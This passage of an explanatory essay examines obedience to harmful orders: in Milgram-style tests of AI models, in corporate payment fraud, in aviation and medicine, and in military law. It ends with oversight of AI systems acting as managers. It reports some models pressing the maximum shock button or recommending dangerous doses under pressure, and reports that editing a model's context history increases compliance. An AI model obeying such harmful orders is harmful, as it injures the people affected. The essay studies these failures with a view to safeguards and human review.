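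*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* gave 20 models unsafe medical orders under pressures modeled on those in Milgram's experiments. It distinguishes obeying a harmful order from inventing facts and from bias. A model could know that a dose was dangerous and still recommend it because a doctor had insisted.

### Milgram's experiment with AI models

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested whether 11 AI models that anyone can download would refuse to give electric shocks. Each model played the teacher and had 12 shock buttons, while simple scripted programs played the experimenter and the learner. The model had to begin each reply with one word showing whether it had pressed the button or refused, and could then add comments. The experimenter answered the first five refusals in a session by insisting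 that the model continue, and the sixth ended the session. This made stopping somewhat easier than in Milgram's experiment, where the experimenter's prods started over each time a participant gave in.

In the plainest version of the experiment, the models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 sessions, or about 20 percent, compared with 65 percent in Milgram's baseline. The paper's title and summary make the models sound more obedient than this. Three models accounted for 63 of the 65 sessions: Liquid AI's LFM2 (28 of 30), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B (20 of 30) and Google's Gemma 3n (15 of 30). The other eight went to the end in two of 240 sessions, though most of them gave several shocks before they stopped. On average, the highest button a model pressed was about the seventh.

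In one variation, the researchers deleted the comments that a model had added to its earlier replies, leaving only the record of whether it had pressed the button. The number of sessions that reached the last button rose from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3 went from none of its 30 sessions to 18. With the model's earlier doubts removed, its history showed mostly compliance, and it probably continued that pattern. Companies that run AI agents do delete such text to save money, so they could make their agents more obedient by accident. But DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3n account for 33 of the 40 extra sessions, so it is unclear how many other models would be affected.

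In another version, the researchers inserted false button presses into the record on every other turn, as though the model had already complied. This raised the total to 101. Something similar could happen in an organization when one AI system takes over a task after another has done the first few steps. Threatening to shut the model down made little difference, with 61 sessions reaching the end.

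The models may also have sometimes refused in a way that the software did not count. More than a third of the replies from the two OpenAI models in the plainest version broke the required format. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect, but have not confirmed, that most of these were refusals. The program discarded each invalid reply and asked again, and the model might then press the button. A human clerk's refusal would count however it was worded, but if these replies were refusals, a model could object without any human finding out.

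As with Milgram's volunteers, it is hard to know how the models interpreted the situation. Their training data almost certainly included descriptions of the original experiment, and they may have treated the session as a story or a test. The researchers ran no significance tests, turned off content filters, and included several small models but none of the leading closed ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the most capable systems of late 2026 would do.

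The results show that models differ enormously. Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button in 240 sessions, while LFM2 pressed it in 230. A general who wants obedient soldiers is largely limited to the people in the country, but someone staffing an organization with AI systems could test a dozen models in an afternoon and keep the one that never refused.

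## How organizations guard against orders that should not be obeyed

A company needs different safeguards against a criminal impersonating its finance director and a real finance director who steals, even though both can send a clerk the same instruction. An authenticity check, such as calling the director back, exposes only the impostor. Stopping the real director requires checking whether the order itself is legal. Authenticity checks are easier to make routine because anyone can make a phone call, while a legality check requires someone to judge the order and perhaps defy the person who gave it.

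### One payment, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email from the chief financial officer asking for a $2 million payment to a new supplier by the end of the day. The clerk ignores the telephone number in the email and calls the officer on the number in the company directory. This normally exposes an impostor, because the real officer answers and knows nothing about the payment. Sometimes an employee can check in person. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes someone who received an urgent, well-written payment request that appeared to come from a boss sitting in the next seat. The employee, rather than the sender, has to choose how to make contact, and the check at Arup went wrong on this point.

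Next, a colleague who can't send payments calls the supplier on a number found independently, confirms the bank details, and adds the supplier to the company's records. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. This check catches an impostor who gives a real supplier's name with his own account number, but not one who opened an account in the name he gave the clerk.

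A company can hold the first payment to any new supplier for a day and require a second manager to approve it. The delay gives the officer being impersonated time to hear about the payment. The second approval helps only if that manager checks the order independently, since two people who read the same forged email can both believe it.

Suppose the officer did send the email and secretly owns the supplier. The officer confirms the request by telephone, the supplier's details are correct, and the day passes without anyone objecting. Every authenticity check has worked correctly, but the theft can still go ahead. The second manager is the first person likely to stop it, by asking what the company is buying and reading the contract. A manager who asks only whether the officer wants the payment made will approve it, and one whose bonus depends on the officer may well do the same. An auditor who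 reports to the board may discover the theft later, perhaps months after the money has gone.

### Executives who override the controls

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases of fraud committed by people inside organizations. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the median loss caused by owners and executives was more than nine times that caused by ordinary employees. Executives control more money, which probably explains part of the gap. They can also override controls and know where the weaknesses are, as the association's Andi McNeal explained in ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024).

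Overriding a control is less common than not having one. The accounting firm PBMares reports that a lack of controls accounted for 33 percent of the 2026 fraud cases, overridden controls for 19 percent, and a lack of management review for 18 percent. The median loss was 55 percent lower at organizations with management review than at those without it. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives similar figures for surprise audits (50 percent) and for job rotation and compulsory vacations (49 percent), which let someone new see the records. However, all of these organizations were victims of fraud, and those with surprise audits probably differ from the others in many ways, so the audits may explain only part of the lower losses.

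Calling back to confirm an order does not guard against a wrongful order that an executive really gave. In the accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, nobody doubted who was giving the instructions. In 2000 the accountant Betty Vinson and a colleague made false entries on instructions from above. They thought the entries were wrong and planned to resign, but stayed after the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, told them that he would take responsibility. Vinson continued making false entries until the company's internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002, and she later went to prison for five months. Sullivan did give them reasons, including that the problem was temporary, so they did not obey entirely without persuasion.

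### Training people to spot false messages

Many organizations send their staff fake phishing emails, which try to get people to click on a harmful link, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking.

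Over eight months, the lessons lowered the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more, with fewer than 2 percent of people clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31 percent on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent had clicked at least once. The hospital also required a longer annual security course, but people who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

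The result was weak partly because people ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions lasted under 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later. They may already have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a lesson without exercises did not improve.

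Lowering the click rate by 1.7 percentage points gives little protection against a criminal who can email many people. On average across the ten emails, about 13.8 percent of the control group clicked. If training lowers that to 12.1 percent and people decide independently, a criminal who emails 20 employees still has a 92 percent chance of at least one click, compared with 95 percent without training.

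Most earlier research had found that such lessons help, but much of it took place in laboratories, where volunteers paid more attention to the lessons. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, was even less encouraging than the San Diego study. It followed about 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months and found that voluntary lessons of this kind did not help and may have made people more likely to click. In a smaller, later study by the same researchers, emails warning of consequences for clicking worked as well as the training, which suggests that the training mostly serves as a reminder.

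None of these experiments tested an order to send money, and a clerk may be more careful about sending $2 million than about clicking a link. Still, they are a good reason to rely more on the payment process than on the clerk's ability to spot a fake. A callback on a known number works even if the email has fooled the clerk, as long as the clerk makes the call.

### Training people to speak up

People who notice that something is wrong still need to tell a superior. Airlines began training crews to do this after a series of crashes in which junior officers saw a problem but did not press it. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear fault, and ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted. The training, called crew resource management, teaches captains to invite objections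 and junior officers to state them plainly.

In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major American airline accidents and found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to properly monitor or challenge a colleague's mistakes. It is less clear how much the training helped. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations in 2006 and found that participants generally liked it, but that its effects on learning and behavior were mixed. They could not establish whether it had made flying safer. Crashes are rare, and aircraft and procedures have improved over the same period, so even a large effect on safety would be hard to isolate.

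Results in medicine are also mixed. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave practicing anesthesiologists a workshop on speaking up, some before a simulated operation and others after it. Those who took it beforehand were no more likely to challenge a colleague during the simulation. Research on nursing students cited by JoVE, a publisher of science videos, suggests that a sense of duty to question bad practice may not outweigh the wish to be accepted by the team. A workshop does little to change that, because students still have to work with the same people afterward.

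Hospitals have also changed how staff take orders. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients may use verbal orders only infrequently, and the person who takes one commonly writes it down and reads it back. In a 2004 study by Joan Barenfanger and colleagues, reading back exposed errors in 29 of 822 telephone calls reporting laboratory results, or 3.5 percent. But reading an order back does not check whether it is authentic or legal. If Hofling's nurses had repeated "20 milligrams of Astroten" to Dr. Smith, he would have confirmed it. Electronic orders provide more protection because the doctor has to log in and the software can flag a dose above the limit. A pharmacist can also refuse to supply the drug.

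### Reporting an order to someone else

Employees who can't stop an order may still be able to report it. According to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*, tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in the 2026 study, more than any other method. (Brady Ware, an accounting firm, credits all of these tips to employees, but ACFE found that employees supplied 55 percent of them, so they exposed about 24 percent of the frauds.)

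People overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. In an experiment that Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published in 2012, a researcher told 149 Dutch students to write a statement urging friends to join a frightening and apparently unethical study. The students could report the researcher to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox. About 77 percent wrote the statement, 14 percent refused, and 9 percent reported him. When the team described the situation to other students, nearly two thirds said they would report him and fewer than 4 percent said they would obey. The researcher had no power over the students' careers, so fear of retaliation can hardly explain why so few used the form.

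Fear of retaliation is reasonable in most workplaces. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey for 2020, 79 percent of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, though some may have blamed an unrelated setback on their having reported it. Legal protection can also be weak in practice. Richard Moberly (2007) studied the first three years of an American law protecting people who report corporate fraud and found that only 3.6 percent of those who complained of retaliation won at the first stage, though some of the complaints were presumably unfounded.

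Since 2017, the Follow the Rules Act has protected American federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. According to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, most of them don't know that they have this right. The reasons, according to Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders*, include that the major unions' websites did not describe it and that even some employment lawyers had not heard of it. The law doesn't help employees who don't know about it, just as the warning about false policemen did not help the restaurant staff who did not recall it.

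### The law of superior orders

Judging whether an order is legal is hardest for soldiers, because a court may punish them for obeying or for refusing. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, let judges treat a defendant's orders as a reason to reduce his sentence but not to acquit him. A United Nations commission drew up a slightly different rule, Nuremberg Principle IV, in 1950. The United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* quotes it as saying that orders do not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". A man who would have been shot for refusing might therefore have a defense, but the policemen at Józefów would not, since their commander had offered to excuse them from taking part.

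Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is more generous to soldiers in some cases. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* explains that soldiers can use superior orders as a defense only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". An order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always counts as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defense is available only for war crimes.

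The article was a compromise, according to Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*. Some governments wanted no such defense. Others, led by the United States, argued that armies need quick obedience and that soldiers often can't judge an order in the middle of a war. The court first interpreted the article in its judgment of Al Hassan, who had served the armed group that ruled Timbuktu. The judges held that the defense covers people who commit a crime themselves but not those who help someone else commit it. The *Al Hassan Symposium* objects that a soldier who arranges transport from a distant command center may have even less chance of seeing what the order is for. That seems right, and anyone given one small part of a larger task faces the same difficulty.

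American military law presumes that orders are lawful. Maurer (2026), a former military lawyer, explains in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that a subordinate disobeys at his own risk unless the order is patently illegal. If he obeys and is tried for what he did, he can plead that he was following orders, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

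These rules make obeying the safer choice whenever a soldier is unsure. He has a defense if he obeys an order that turns out to be unlawful, provided it was not obviously so, but not if he refuses one that turns out to be lawful. Ghiotto (2025), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, cites a soldier named Kisala who refused an anthrax vaccination because he thought the order unlawful. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The chain of command that gave the order also decides whether to prosecute someone who refuses it. The *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a group that monitors the American government, proposes taking such cases away from the chain of command, as Congress has already done with sexual assault.

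POGO describes the duty to refuse unlawful orders as part of the military code. Maurer points out that the code punishes disobeying a lawful order but has no offense of obeying an unlawful one. The duty to refuse "clearly illegal orders" comes from the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example.

Few orders are that clear. In 2025 the United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats that it said were smuggling drugs. According to Maurer, most of the experts who commented thought the strikes were illegal, but nothing in the court-martial manual's account of lawful orders would have shown a drone operator that they were. The order came through the chain of command and concerned a military mission. Ghiotto worries that a president could give a "gloss of lawfulness" even to an order to kill a political rival by declaring an insurrection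 and citing emergency powers. Once the president's lawyers had produced a plausible argument, the soldiers would only have to assume that somebody qualified had checked it.

UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty service members and found that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders. Another 9 percent would "obey any order" and 9 percent did not know, according to the researchers' account in Minnesota Lawyer (2025). In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the poll, said that whether they would actually disobey is a "murkier question." Hofling's questionnaire is a reason to share that doubt. The poll also measured only whether people know the rule, not whether they could apply it to a case like the boat strikes.

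If there is time, soldiers can ask for help from the Orders Project, which offers in its *Legal Guidance for Military Personnel* to put them in touch with experienced lawyers outside the chain of command. Maurer proposes that Congress define an unlawful order and make it a crime to knowingly give one or to fail to disobey one. A definition would help with some uncertain cases, but the men at Józefów did not need one to see that shooting children was wrong, and a clearer rule would not have made it easier to step out in front of their comrades.

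### What the checks cost

*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) argues that a military force is dangerous if it carries out any order it is given, and also if it is quick to refuse. An officer who refuses every lawful order that seems harmful has put his own judgment above that of an elected government. Shulkitas proposes that an officer with a serious constitutional concern put it in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. This takes very little time and leaves evidence, but it doesn't prevent the act, and officers will use it only if they trust that it won't end their careers. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers need to be able to challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation.

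Ordinary companies face a similar choice on a smaller scale. If a company makes 500 payments a day and a callback takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 42 hours, or roughly five full-time employees. If it calls back only for new suppliers and changed bank details, and there are ten of those a day, the calls take 50 minutes. A criminal normally needs the money to go to a new account, so the narrower rule gives up little protection against impostors. A dishonest executive could still overpay an existing supplier.

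Too many checks can also make each one less effective. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were presumably unnecessary, but people who dismiss warnings all day may also dismiss an important one. Organizations can reasonably save the slowest checks for orders that are large, unusual or impossible to reverse, and let people carry out the rest on trust.

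### When an AI system really holds the post

Callbacks and second approvers protect against a criminal who uses AI to imitate a chief executive. They help much less if the company has made an AI system the manager, as Andon Labs did at Andon Market. An employee who gets a strange instruction and calls the manager on the usual number will reach the same AI system, which will confirm it. Like the clerk with a dishonest finance officer, the employee has to ask whether the manager is allowed to give the order.

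Employees will find that question easier to answer if the owner decides in advance what orders the manager may give. For example, an owner could let an AI manager buy up to $500 of stock a day but forbid it to handle dismissals or anything involving dangerous goods. The bank or the payroll software should enforce these limits, because an AI manager can lose track of a written rule, as Luna did with its own handbook. Singapore's official framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, likewise recommends restricting what agents can access and requiring human approval at important points.

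A harmful project can get past limits on single orders if it is divided into small orders that are each permitted. Shulkitas says officers often see only a fragment of a larger pattern, so he wants their objections to go to someone with a wider view. A company could do the same by having one person regularly read an AI manager's instructions to all of its staff together and receive employees' questions.

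Having a second AI system read the instructions may not be much of a check. If it is a copy of the manager's model, it is likely to miss the same problems. Companies already avoid letting one employee both request and approve a payment, and they have as much reason to avoid letting two copies of one model do so.

People also need a human they can appeal to. The right of review in the EU's Platform Work Directive helps a driver who has lost work, but it comes after the decision and doesn't protect outsiders whom an order might harm. An employee should be able to pause a doubtful order until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer needs enough time to examine the order and the authority to cancel it. Employees also need to be able to appeal to someone outside the company, in case the owner approves of what the AI manager is doing.

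Requiring human approval would make an AI manager's skill at persuasion matter again. A manager that could otherwise send $2 million on its own authority would have to give a person a reason for the payment, and that person might refuse if the reason was weak. This works only while the person considers the reasons, and an approver who has agreed to the last thousand requests may well agree to the next one without reading it.
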